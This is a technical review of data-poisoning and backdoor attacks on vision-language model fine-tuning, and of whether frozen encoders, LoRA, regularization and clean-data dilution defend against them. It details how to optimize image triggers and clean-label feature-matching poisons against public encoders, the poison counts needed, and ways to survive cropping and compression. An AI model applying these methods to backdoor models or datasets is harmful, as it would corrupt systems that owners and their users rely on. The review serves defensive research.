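# Frozen encoders, LoRA, regularization and clean-data dilution as protection against poisoned vision-language fine-tuning data

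## How vision-language models are fine-tuned and how their data is poisoned

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. It can caption a photograph, read a chart or answer a question about a street scene. Few people train one from scratch. Most fine-tune a published model, called the base model, by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples of their task. Those examples often come from the web, crowdworkers or somebody else's dataset, so strangers may have written some of them. In data poisoning, someone deliberately inserts examples that teach the model something its owner did not want.

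Whoever fine-tunes a vision-language model makes three choices, usually based more on cost and accuracy than on security. The first is which parts of the model to train and which to freeze, or leave unchanged. The second is how far the weights may move, which can be limited by regularization (a penalty or constraint added to training) or by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small correction to the original weights. The third is how much to dilute data of doubtful origin by mixing in clean data. Freezing, limiting weight changes and dilution all restrict what a few bad examples can change, so each might weaken a poison, but each might also make the model worse at its task.

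### One image on its way to an answer

A typical VLM has three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. For example, a user might give the VLM LLaVA-1.5 a photo of a car dashboard with one warning light on and ask, "Which light is this?" Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA-1.5 from public components and public data in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*.

The photo goes in at 336 by 336 pixels. The vision encoder, a network called CLIP that learned from pairs of images and captions, cuts it into a grid of 24 by 24 patches and returns one list of numbers (a feature vector) for each. That makes 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024), a bilingual model built on the same design. The language model's word vectors are 5,120 numbers long in that version, so the projector, a small two-layer network, converts every feature vector to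 that length. The language model then processes the 576 converted vectors together with the vectors for the words of the question, and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

*Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022), an earlier model from DeepMind, connects the parts differently. A resampler condenses the image features into 64 vectors, however large the image. New cross-attention layers, inserted between the layers of the language model, let it use those vectors. A gate set to zero at the start multiplies the output of each new layer, so training begins from a model that behaves exactly like the text-only original. Models of this design appear often in the literature on attacks.

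### What training changes

Fine-tuning a VLM on triplets of image, instruction and desired answer is called visual instruction tuning, after the paper that introduced the first LLaVA, by Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. For an image I, an instruction x and a desired answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the training loss is the negative log-likelihood of the answer:

L = −[ log p(y₁ | I, x) + log p(y₂ | I, x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | I, x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁) ]

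Each term is the model's log-probability for the correct next token, given the image, the instruction and the answer so far. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, that token adds about 0.7 to the loss; at 0.01 it adds about 4.6. The loss includes only the answer tokens, so the image and the instruction affect the predictions, but the model isn't trained to predict them.

Training then nudges each weight in the direction that lowers L. Freezing a part means skipping that step for its weights:

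| Frozen | Vision encoder | Projector | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | updated | updated | updated |
| Encoder | unchanged | updated | updated |
| Encoder and language model | unchanged | updated | unchanged |
| Language model | updated | updated | unchanged |

In a Flamingo-style model the resampler and the cross-attention layers take the projector's place in this table.

A poisoned example contributes to the loss like any other example, whichever components are frozen. If the encoder is frozen, the example can change only the projector and the language model. If the language model is frozen too, the gradient still passes back through its fixed weights and updates the projector. Freezing therefore limits which weights a poisoned example can change, but does not keep the example out of training.

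### LoRA

LoRA restricts the updates in another way. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed it as a cheap way to adapt very large language models. Take a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W₀ and replaces it in the computation with

W₀ + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. Only A and B receive updates. B starts at zero, so BA is zero too and training starts exactly at the base model. (In practice a constant, α/r, scales the correction.) Afterwards one can add BA to W₀ and store the result as an ordinary matrix, so the fine-tuned model runs no slower than before.

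Full fine-tuning of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix updates all 16,777,216 of its numbers. At rank 8, LoRA trains only B and A, which hold 4,096 × 8 numbers each, or 65,536 together, which is 1/256 of the full count.

LoRA's rank limits how many independent directions its correction to the weights can have, but not how large the correction can be, so a LoRA model can in principle end up far from its base model. A regularizer that penalizes distance from the base model, by contrast, discourages large changes. Whether a low-rank correction can still encode hidden behaviour is an experimental question that researchers have studied mostly in text-only models.

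### What common recipes freeze

Many projects copied the training recipe of the first LLaVA, which kept the vision encoder frozen throughout. Liu and colleagues first trained only the projector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained the projector and the language model together on 158,000 instruction examples. LLaVA-1.5 kept this scheme, increased the instruction data to 665,000 examples, and comes in fully fine-tuned and LoRA versions. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) lists both versions at two model sizes, and the vision encoder is frozen in all four. The published hyperparameters also set weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights, to zero, so anyone who runs the recipe unchanged gets a frozen encoder but no weight penalty.

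Flamingo goes further and freezes both the encoder and the language model, so that only the resampler and the cross-attention layers learn.

The encoders are mostly public. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists 13 open models that attack papers commonly use, and nine of them use either CLIP ViT-L or EVA ViT-g as their pretrained encoder. An attacker can download the same encoder as the victim. If the victim leaves it frozen, the attacker can compute in advance the features it will produce for any image.

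Newer recipes are less uniform. Alibaba trained the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model family, from scratch and kept training it through all three phases of pre-training. It then froze the encoder for both steps of post-training, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). For the successor, the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a first stage that trains only the projector (which Qwen calls the merger) and three later stages that train everything. It doesn't specify which parts supervised fine-tuning updates. A later distillation step tunes the language model on text alone.

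The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) summarizes current practice differently. It describes a first stage that trains the projector while the encoder and language model are frozen, followed by instruction tuning that updates all parameters. It names LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL among its examples and notes that implementations vary, but both of those models' own papers report a frozen encoder during instruction tuning.

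People who adapt a finished model to their own task still often freeze the encoder. *Read Before You Use* (2026) fine-tunes two sizes of Qwen3-VL with rank-16 LoRA on the language model and freezes the encoder and merger. *VisDoT* (2026) freezes the encoder in all four of its models, which come from three families. It trains some with LoRA and one with full fine-tuning of the projector and language model. *VisionFoundry* (2026), by contrast, trains the encoder, projector and language model of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with the encoder at a tenth of the learning rate of the other two. It also adapts Llama 3.2 Vision by training the encoder and freezing the language model, the reverse of LLaVA's usual approach.

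Whether the encoder is frozen or trainable seems to matter little for ordinary accuracy. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) compares the two during post-training, averaging over six benchmarks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 61.9% with a frozen encoder and 62.5% with a trainable one. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 68.6% frozen and 68.4% trainable when training was done in stages, and 66.9% and 67.7% when the stages were merged. Differences on single benchmarks were larger, up to about three points, and went in both directions. None of these runs used poisoned data, so they show only how freezing affects ordinary accuracy. The effect could well be different for tasks with unfamiliar images, such as medical scans.

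### Three kinds of poison

Most poisons in this literature plant a backdoor, attacker-chosen behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger.

An image trigger is a visual pattern, such as a small blue star. Suppose an attacker pastes the star into the corner of a hundred training photos and changes the answer for each to "Have a nice day." A model fine-tuned on them may caption ordinary photos correctly but produce the greeting whenever a photo contains the star.

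A text trigger is part of the instruction. For example, an attacker might add the unusual phrase "by lamplight" to a hundred questions and end each answer with praise for an invented brand of tea. Some attacks, such as VL-Trojan, combine image and text triggers.

A feature-matching poison needs no trigger when the model is in use. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Shadowcast*, give a dashboard example. The attacker takes a photo of a low-fuel light, with a caption that correctly describes a low-fuel light, and changes the pixels very slightly so that the encoder's output resembles its output for a check-engine light. In symbols, the attacker looks for a poison image x_p that minimizes

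‖F(x_p) − F(x_o)‖₂ subject to ‖x_p − x_d‖_∞ ≤ ε

Here F is the vision encoder, x_o a check-engine photo, x_d the low-fuel photo, and ε the most that any pixel value may change (8/255 in the paper's experiments). A person inspecting the pair sees a low-fuel light with a matching caption, but during training the model links check-engine features to low-fuel text. It may later misidentify a check-engine light in an unaltered photo as a low-fuel light. Poisons whose text fits the visible image are called clean-label. The blue star examples are dirty-label because "Have a nice day" describes nothing in the photo, so a careful reader could catch them.

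In all of these cases the attacker supplies data but does not control the training. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on VLMs, separates such data-level attacks from training-level attacks, in which the adversary controls the training, can write a custom loss and may then release the tampered model for others to use. The distinction matters for defence because freezing the encoder and penalizing weights for moving away from the base model both depend on the base model being clean. If the encoder already contains a backdoor, freezing it preserves the backdoor, and the penalty keeps the weights close to the compromised version.

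### Measuring an attack

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker supplied. A hundred poisoned examples in a set of 10,000 give a rate of 1%. Adding 10,000 clean examples halves the rate to 0.5%, but the model still trains on the same hundred poisoned examples in every pass through the data. Studies of dilution therefore have to distinguish the poisoning rate from the number of poisoned examples.

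The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked test inputs on which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, these inputs contain the trigger, while for a feature-matching poison they are unaltered photos of the targeted concept.

ASR needs to be measured both with and without the trigger, because a model may produce the unwanted output anyway. In *BackdoorVLM*, one attack on LLaVA-1.5 uses a small image patch to trigger a jailbreak, in which the model complies with harmful requests. At a poisoning rate of about 1%, the patch had very little effect. ASR was 32.3% with the patch and 26.1% without it, while the original model complied 35.6% of the time before any fine-tuning.

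Clean performance is the model's score on ordinary inputs. The usual measure for captions is CIDEr, which compares a caption with ones people wrote for the same image, and the usual measure for visual questions is accuracy. CIDEr depends heavily on the style of the answer. In the same benchmark, the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 37.6 on captions and its poisoned, fine-tuned versions scored around 138, while accuracy on visual questions fell from 83.1 to about 81.7. The model had probably learned to write captions in the format of the reference set, so a rise in CIDEr after fine-tuning is poor evidence that a defence did not make the model worse.

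A low ASR means little if clean performance has collapsed. A model that returns an empty string to every question has an ASR of zero. If a defence cut ASR from 95% to 5% but also cut accuracy on visual questions from 76% to 20%, nobody would deploy the resulting model. Milder losses are harder to spot. A very low learning rate, or a recipe that freezes nearly everything, may prevent the model from learning the backdoor only because it prevents the model from learning much at all, including the task. A fair comparison runs a restricted and an unrestricted recipe on the same poisoned data and measures both task performance and ASR.

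## Trigger attacks tested on models with a frozen vision encoder

An image trigger affects the language model only by changing the vision encoder's output features. If the encoder is frozen, training cannot enlarge that change, so a pattern that barely affects the features might fail as a trigger whatever the rest of the model learns.

The clearest evidence that this happens comes from *VL-Trojan* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2024; published in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in 2025). The researchers ran into the obstacle while attacking OpenFlamingo, an open copy of Flamingo, and then designed a trigger to get around it. Like *VL-Trojan*, most of the other studies in this section are attack papers that took the frozen encoder as given and were not designed to test freezing as a defence.

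### Two answers to nearly the same input

Liang and colleagues kept to Flamingo's own recipe, so OpenFlamingo's encoder (CLIP ViT-L/14) and language model stayed frozen. Suppose an attacker pastes a small patch onto a photo of a sheep and changes the caption to say that the photo shows a banana. Write F(x) for the encoder's features of the clean photo and F(x′) for its features of the photo with the patch. Training tries to raise two probabilities at once:

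p(ordinary caption | F(x), instruction) and p(banana caption | F(x′), instruction)

If the patch hardly changes the features, F(x′) is almost equal to F(x), and training demands two different answers to almost the same input.

If the patch did not change the features at all, the trainable layers could not tell patched photos from clean ones. The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so at a poisoning rate of 0.5% the model would give the banana caption a probability of about 0.5%, with or without the patch, and would almost never write it. A real patch changes the features somewhat, and the trainable layers can learn to respond to the difference, but they have to learn it from a few poisoned examples while thousands of clean examples with very similar features train them to write ordinary captions.

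Training can resolve this conflict if the encoder is trainable, because it can change the encoder until patched images produce distinct features. Liang and colleagues plotted the features and found that clean and triggered images formed two separate clusters with a trainable encoder but overlapped heavily with a frozen one.

### How ordinary triggers did

For the main experiment, Liang and colleagues put triggers into 116 examples of an image-captioning set, or 0.5% of the data, which implies a total of about 23,000 examples. They trained for three passes over the data and counted an attack as successful if the caption of a triggered test image contained the word "banana". The test images came from COCO and Flickr30K, two standard collections of captioned photos.

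| Trigger | ASR, COCO | ASR, Flickr30K | Clean CIDEr, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 87.2 |
| Small patch (BadNet) | 37.3% | 52.8% | 88.0 |
| Pattern blended over the image (Blended) | 30.7% | 24.5% | 88.5 |
| Hidden pattern made for each image (ISSBA) | 10.4% | 12.1% | 89.9 |
| Sine-wave stripes (SIG) | 0.9% | 0.2% | 86.1 |
| Altered image frequencies (FTrojan) | 0.8% | 0.1% | 89.8 |
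| Optimized image and text triggers | 99.8% | 99.9% | 87.2 |

Clean CIDEr stayed within three points of the unattacked model's score in every row, so poor captioning ability doesn't explain why the weak triggers failed.

Even so, freezing the encoder protected against only some triggers. The two frequency-type triggers had almost no effect, but the plain patch, one of the crudest triggers, still made the model mention a banana in more than a third of its COCO captions, too often to call the model safe.

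The results were similar when the training task differed from the test task. Liang and colleagues put the same number of poisoned examples into a larger dataset that teaches a model to spot differences between two images, so the poisoned examples made up only 0.16% of the data. When tested on COCO captions, the patch reached 26.8%, the blended pattern 37.2%, and the other three ordinary triggers less than 3% each. The optimized triggers reached 99.98%.

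### A trigger made for the frozen encoder

An attacker with a copy of the encoder can optimize the image trigger to move the features of triggered images away from those of the clean originals and toward one another. Triggered images then form the kind of separate cluster that a trainable encoder would have produced by itself. The victim's trainable layers only have to connect that cluster with the attacker's answer.

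Liang and colleagues tested the two aims separately at a poisoning rate of 0.25%, or about 58 examples. The plain patch had an ASR of 0.7% on COCO. A trigger optimized only to move away from clean features reached 89.0%, one optimized only to bring triggered images together reached 16.6%, and one optimized for both reached 96.7%. These results support the overlap explanation more strongly than the feature plots do, because the encoder was frozen and the amount of poison was the same in every run, yet the attack went from useless to reliable once the features separated.

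Separation also reduced the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or 23 examples, the optimized attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the ordinary triggers had success rates close to zero. At this rate, success depended somewhat on the attacker's chosen answer. It varied with the object named and tended to fall as the target phrase grew from one word to six.

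An attacker without the victim's encoder did much worse. Liang and colleagues optimized image triggers on three other CLIP encoders and used them against the same OpenFlamingo model, again at 0.5%:

| Encoder the attacker used | Image trigger only | Image and text triggers |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 (the victim's own) | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.1% | 97.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | 0.7% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 64.6% | 99.8% |

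Triggers made with two of the substitutes failed almost completely. Those made with the third kept about 65%, even though its architecture is the least like the victim's. A defender therefore can't rely on a mismatch between the substitute and the victim's encoder for protection, especially if the victim uses a popular public encoder.

Adding a text trigger, a short string of characters in the instruction, restored the attack in all three cases. The string doesn't pass through the vision encoder, so freezing the encoder doesn't weaken it. However, the attacker must now get the string into the user's question as well as the pattern into the image. The text trigger also needed enough poisoned data to work. At a poison rate of 0.25%, the text trigger alone reached only 1.0%.

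All three sizes of OpenFlamingo (3, 4 and 9 billion parameters) use the same vision encoder, so a given trigger changes the image features equally in each. ASR still rose in most cases between the 3B and 9B models, which use language models from the same family. The plain patch did better on the 4B model, which has a different language model, than on the 9B. ASR evidently depends both on how far the features overlap and on how well the rest of the model can use a small difference between them.

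When Liang and colleagues placed up to four clean examples in the prompt before the test image, the ordinary triggers became less effective but the optimized ones did not. They attribute this to the clean examples drawing the model toward the image's ordinary content, which is enough to outweigh a trigger whose features are close to clean ones.

### More poison and unfamiliar images

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied ordinary triggers more broadly in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*. As in *VL-Trojan*, which has the same first two authors, they attacked OpenFlamingo with captioning data and trained only the layers that connect image and text. Fine-tuning raised clean CIDEr on COCO from about 74 to 87, so the model was learning its task.

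Ordinary triggers became reliable as the poisoning rate rose. The patch had an ASR of 0.7% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 24.1% at 0.5%, 75.2% at 1% and 99.5% at 5%, so any protection the frozen encoder gave against it was gone by 5%. At 10%, all six image triggers that Liang and colleagues tried had ASRs above 76%.

The blended pattern needed far less poisoned data, reaching 92.1% attack success at a 0.5% poisoning rate, compared with 30.7% at the same rate in *VL-Trojan*. The model family and the type of trigger were the same, so the gap probably comes from details such as how strongly the pattern shows. The later study used random noise over the whole image at 20% opacity. A stronger pattern changes the features more, and an attacker willing to use a visible trigger may not need to optimize anything.

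The poisoning rate is also a poor way to compare risk across datasets. In a mixed set of about 350,000 examples, Liang and colleagues found that the patch reached 80.0% at a rate of 0.2% and 97.5% at 0.5%. The lower rate amounts to about 700 poisoned examples, six times as many as in the main *VL-Trojan* experiment. The two datasets differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of the rate, but it does show that a low rate doesn't make a large dataset safe.

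The study was mainly about domain shift, a difference between the images a model is trained on and those it is later given. The researchers used an image generator to convert the training images to an expressionist style or to a muted, detailed style that they called realism. They poisoned 5% of the images, trained OpenFlamingo, and tested it on ordinary COCO photos. The patch's success rate fell from 99.5% without a shift to 7.7% after training on expressionist images and 14.3% after training on realist ones. The blended pattern stayed above 98% in both cases, while a trigger that slightly warps the image fell below 1%.

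A few ordinary images undid most of this apparent protection. When 2% of the training set kept its original style, the patch recovered to 87.6% in the expressionist mix and 44.5% in the realist one. At 10%, it reached 92.6% and 86.0%. People usually fine-tune on images that resemble the ones they expect in use, so few would benefit from a shift this complete.

In the CVPR 2025 version, Liang and colleagues added an attack called MABA, which places a simple, conspicuous trigger on the part of the image that most influences the answer. The trigger isn't tuned to the victim's encoder. They scored each attack by the share of its success that remained after the shift, with 1 meaning all of it. On OpenFlamingo, the plain patch scored 0.13 and 0.18 in the two styles, and MABA scored 0.81 and 0.77. They report that MABA exceeded 97% ASR at a poisoning rate of 0.2%.

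On BLIP-2, another model with a small connecting module, MABA scored only 0.21 and 0.26. Liang and colleagues suggest that BLIP-2 may be more robust because fine-tuning can modify fewer of its parameters. That explanation doesn't fit their earlier results very well, because without a shift the patch had reached 99.7% on BLIP-2 at a 5% poisoning rate. The model therefore had enough trainable parameters to learn a backdoor, but the backdoor seems to have carried over badly to other images.

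### Does a small trainable part protect the model?

The idea that fewer trainable parameters mean fewer backdoors began with a result in the 2024 version. At a poisoning rate of 5%, Liang and colleagues found attack success rates (ASRs) between 1.3% and 3.2% for eight triggers on LLaVA, while one of those triggers, a patch, reached more than 99% on OpenFlamingo and BLIP-2. They attributed the low rates to LLaVA's small number of trainable parameters and proposed limiting that number as a defence. They also reported that the blended trigger reached 99.3% when they raised the poisoning rate to 10%.

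Later experiments on LLaVA-1.5 contradict the 5% result. In *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained only the projector, poisoned 5% of 6,000 COCO images, and measured ASRs of 98.6% to 100% for four ordinary triggers, with clean CIDEr near 139. The LLaVA model in the 2024 study may have learned little from any fine-tuning, since its clean CIDEr was only about 50 in every run, and this could explain the difference. The two studies used different versions of LLaVA and different training settings, so this is a guess, but it is more plausible than a protective effect that disappears when even fewer parts are trained.

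*ProjLens* (2026), a study of how backdoors work inside the projector, gives a more detailed picture. It covers LLaVA-1.5-7B with the encoder and language model frozen and one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. Four triggers succeeded:

- noise over the whole image, which made the model refuse to answer (91.8%)
- a colour patch in a fixed position, which added an unwanted sentence (98.3%)
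- an icon in a random position, which produced the caption of a different image (97.0%)
- an oil-painting style, which made the model comply with harmful requests (82.0%)

The model was learning its ordinary task at the same time. In the refusal experiment, accuracy on clean visual questions rose from 57.9% to 66.7%.

Two smaller triggers failed under the same conditions. A small patch meant to cause refusals reached 1.5%, and a local area of noise reached 7.7%. To find out why, the researchers trained a separate classifier to tell triggered images from clean ones using the projector's output. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale up to 100, was between 71 and 98 for the successful triggers. It was 19 for the small patch and 56 for the local noise.

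This result fits the overlap explanation and comes from a different team and model, but it isn't conclusive. The classifier received the output of a projector that had already been trained on the poisoned data, so a successful backdoor may have caused the separation between the two groups. The classifier also used an average of all the image vectors, which makes small, local patterns harder to detect, whereas the language model receives the vectors separately.

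High success rates with frozen encoders often depend on heavy poisoning. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence on models backdoored by tuning LLaVA-1.5's projector on 3,000 examples, of which 1,500 were poisoned. With half the data poisoned, a model would give the attacker's answer a probability of about one half even if the trigger left the encoder's features unchanged. Such experiments show that a small trainable part can hold a backdoor, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a dataset contains a hundred poisoned examples.

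Frozen encoders are also common in other studies of these attacks. *TrojVLM* (2024) describes a successful attack that changes only the adapter of BLIP-2. *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs* (2025) tests a defence on a model in which only the adapters and word embeddings are trained.

### Several triggers at once

In *MTAttack*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) tried to plant several backdoors, each with its own trigger and answer, in one round of fine-tuning. They attacked MiniGPT-v2, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. They don't list which parts of each model they trained, but they say they followed the developers' official procedures, and they describe public encoders as being used in such models without further tuning. For LLaVA-1.5, the official procedure freezes the encoder.

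Ordinary triggers, each used alone with 400 poisoned images, worked well on LLaVA-1.5. On COCO, the blended pattern reached 99.5%, a simulated reflection 95.7% and the sine-wave stripes 93.3%. Only the warping trigger failed, at 0.0%. The stripes had reached only 0.9% in *VL-Trojan*. The reason for the increase is unclear because the models and training data differ, and Wang and colleagues give the number of poisoned images but not the poisoning rate. Still, a trigger that fails against one model with a frozen encoder may work very well against another.

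Qwen2.5-VL was harder to attack with ordinary triggers. On COCO, the blended pattern reached 44.8%, the reflection 44.4% and the stripes 66.6%. The stripes also damaged the model. GPT-4o rated its captions of clean images 40 out of 100, compared with 73 for the model with the blended trigger. Even the *VL-Trojan* image trigger was inconsistent, reaching 99.5% on COCO but 4.0% on Flickr30K.

The overlap problem takes another form in the experiments with four triggers. On LLaVA-1.5, the four versions of the sine-wave trigger produced the right target only 28.1% of the time and one of the attacker's other answers 70.0% of the time. The model had learned to tell triggered images from clean ones almost perfectly, but it couldn't tell the four triggers apart, since they differed only by a shift of the wave. An attacker who doesn't care which of the harmful answers appears would therefore succeed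 98% of the time.

To fix the confusion, Wang and colleagues optimized the triggers together on the victim's encoder so that each would have its own region of feature space, far from clean images and from the other triggers. With four triggers on COCO, ASR rose to 99.4% on LLaVA-1.5 and 98.5% on Qwen2.5-VL. They also found that the features of triggered images didn't need to resemble those of the target. For example, an image meant to produce a caption about a celebrity doesn't have to resemble that celebrity in feature space. It only has to differ from clean images, which agrees with the ablation in *VL-Trojan*, where moving away from clean features accounted for most of the gain.

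The backdoors persisted when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Qwen2.5-VL again on clean data. ASR stayed above 80% with up to twice the amount of data used in the poisoning stage.

### The missing comparison

*VL-Trojan*, the domain-shift study and *MTAttack* did not measure ASR with the encoder unfrozen, so their results don't show how much freezing helps. *VL-Trojan* does plot features from a trainable encoder, but it reports no ASR for that model.

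The patch might have gone from 37% to nearly 100% if the encoder had been trainable, but the same 116 examples might also have been too few to change a large encoder much at a low learning rate. Weak triggers also fail at low poisoning rates for reasons unrelated to vision. In the domain-shift study, Liang and colleagues tested text triggers, which never pass through the image encoder, at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. A six-character trigger of ordinary text reached 4.8%, a twelve-character one 54.4%, and six characters of rare symbols more than 99%. The success of these triggers also depended on how much they stood out from clean inputs.

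To settle whether freezing the vision encoder protects against trigger attacks, a study would need to compare frozen and trainable encoders using a weak trigger and few poisoned examples. *BackdoorVLM* varies which parts of the model are trained, but it does so at a poisoning rate of 5%, where ordinary triggers already succeed against most models with frozen encoders.

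## Poisons that a frozen encoder does not block

A trigger attack is harder when a frozen encoder produces nearly the same features for two different images, but a feature-matching poison depends on that overlap. The attacker prepares a photo of one thing whose features almost match those of a photo of another, and fine-tuning can't separate those features because the encoder is frozen.

### Why the match lasts

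In the dashboard example from Xu and colleagues' Shadowcast attack, the attacker alters a photo of a low-fuel light before fine-tuning so that the vision encoder produces nearly the same features for it as for a photo of a check-engine light. The projector and language model then receive almost the same input for both photos, so training that makes a low-fuel caption more likely for the altered photo also makes it more likely for the check-engine photo.

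This works only if the match holds while the model trains. With a frozen encoder, F does not change during training, so the match stays as close as when the attacker computed it. The projector and language model may change a lot, but they can separate the two photos only by becoming very sensitive to the small difference that remains in the features. If the encoder is trainable, F changes too, and the features of the two photos can move apart.

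Clean data probably also does little to counteract the poison. When an attacker uses a weak trigger, thousands of clean photos with similar features train the model to write ordinary captions. Here, only correctly captioned photos of check-engine lights directly counteract the poison, and a general captioning dataset may contain hardly any. Thirty poisoned examples can therefore be most of the examples with check-engine features, even if they are a tiny share of the dataset.

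### Thirty poisons among 3,500 clean examples

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 for one pass over the data, using its official LoRA recipe. They kept the encoder frozen and trained the language model with LoRA. They added between 5 and 200 poisons to 3,500 clean images with detailed descriptions.

The attacker needs the victim's vision encoder to make these poisons, but not the projector or language model. Altering one image took an average of 86 seconds on a single GPU. Xu and colleagues generated the captions by having LLaVA-1.5 describe each unaltered photo, then having GPT-3.5 rewrite the description to name the attacker's concept. A caption that fits the photo without naming the concept, such as "a dashboard with an orange symbol", would do little for the attack.

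Two of the four tasks swapped one label for another. One aimed to make the model identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden, and the other to make it read a check-engine light as a low-fuel light. An answer counted as a success only if it named the wrong concept and not the right one. With 30 poisoned samples, less than 1% of the training data, the attack success rate exceeded 60%. With more than 50, it exceeded 95% on the Biden task and 80% on the warning-light task.

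On two standard visual question benchmarks, GQA and VizWiz, the poisoned model scored close to a model trained only on the clean data, so ordinary benchmark tests would not have revealed the poisoning.

The other two attacks aimed to make the model describe junk food as healthy and video games as good for children's physical health. Judging success required interpretation, so Xu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge, and human raters agreed with it 99% of the time. The video-game results need some caution because even the model trained on clean data described gaming as good for physical health for about half the test photos. An ASR of 50% on that task would therefore mean that the poison had no effect.

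The attack also worked on MiniGPT-v2, again with LoRA, where about 50 poisons were enough for an ASR above 50%. These results show that a low-rank update can encode the false association. Xu and colleagues used LoRA throughout, so their results don't show whether full fine-tuning would encode it more strongly.

Ordinary image processing didn't reliably remove the poison. The attack remained effective on all four tasks when the researchers randomly resized and cropped the images during training, and on three of the four when they compressed every training image as a JPEG beforehand. An attacker who expects such processing can include it when optimizing the poison. Doing so made the attack stronger under cropping and, in most cases, under compression.

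Shadowcast is limited to attacking one concept at a time. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, tried to make LLaVA-1.5 describe other images as a cat on a rug. The model gave the cat caption for 86.0% of test photos of golden retrievers when the poisons copied the features of golden retriever photos, but for only 3.4% of COCO images when they copied the features of randomly chosen photos. This fits the idea that the poison succeeds by dominating a small region of feature space, since poisons matched to random photos spread over the whole space, where clean examples vastly outnumber them. Shadowcast also failed on the unrelated pairs of concepts that *BackdoorVLM* tested.

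### Attackers without the victim's encoder

Feature matching depends on knowing the feature extractor F. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, describes the method as reliable when the attacker has the victim's model. It treats differences between feature extractors as the main obstacle and addresses them by matching features in several networks at once, normalizing the distances so that no single network dominates.

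Xu and colleagues tested the simpler case of one substitute model. They made poisons with the encoder of either InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-v2, both different from LLaVA-1.5's, and added them to LLaVA-1.5's training data. The attack became weaker but generally still worked. ASR rose as they added more poisons, except in the junk-food task with poisons made on MiniGPT-v2, where it didn't rise consistently.

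A less common encoder therefore gives some protection, but not enough to rely on. *VL-Trojan* found much the same for optimized triggers. Most people who freeze an encoder use a popular public one, so the attacker usually doesn't need a substitute encoder.

### What changes when every layer can train

Xu and colleagues didn't run Shadowcast with a trainable encoder in the main experiments or the supplement. For VLMs, the conclusion that freezing the encoder helps this attack is therefore inferred from how the attack works.

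The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from the older work on which Shadowcast builds. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, attacked image classifiers in two settings. In one, they froze a pretrained network and trained only its last layer. In the other, they trained every layer. Their goal was narrower than Shadowcast's, because each attack aimed to change the label of one particular test image, the target t. Starting from a base image b of another class, they looked for the poison p that minimizes

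‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²

where f gives the features just before the last layer. The first term brings the poison's features close to the target's, and the second keeps its pixels close to the base image. Shadowcast replaces the second term with a fixed limit on how far any pixel may change.

| | Pretrained layers frozen | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| Network | InceptionV3 | Small AlexNet |
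| Task | Dogs and fish | Ten CIFAR-10 classes |
| One poison | 100% success over 1,099 targets | Failed in the example they examined |
| 50 poisons with a faint overlay of the target | Not needed | About 60% for a bird labelled as a dog, 53% for random airplanes labelled as frogs |

When the earlier layers were frozen, the attack succeeded every time with a single poisoned image among 1,800 clean ones. The classifier's accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%.

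Shafahi and colleagues also looked at how the networks fitted the poison. In the frozen network, the poison's features were fixed close to the target's, so the last layer rotated its decision boundary by 23 degrees on average to give the poison its assigned label, which put the target on the same side. In the fully trainable network, the boundary hardly moved. Instead, the early layers changed until the poison, an altered frog image, had frog-like features again, while the target airplane stayed among the other airplanes in feature space.

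To get around this, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each poison, at up to 30% opacity, and used 50 poisons made from different base images. The network then had trouble separating the target from all the poisons at once, and it often moved the target into the wrong class along with them. The success rate rose to 70% for airplanes that were already hard to classify. The attack failed when they removed only the overlay, removed only the feature matching, or used just one base image.

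The gap between the 100% and 60% success rates doesn't measure the effect of freezing, because the two settings differ in much more than that. The frozen network separated two classes, while the trainable one separated ten. The frozen network's last layer also had 2,048 weights for 1,801 training examples, enough to fit every example including the poison, and Shafahi and colleagues warn that a 100% success rate isn't generally possible. Their evidence about the mechanism is stronger, because they observed the poison and target separating in the trainable network.

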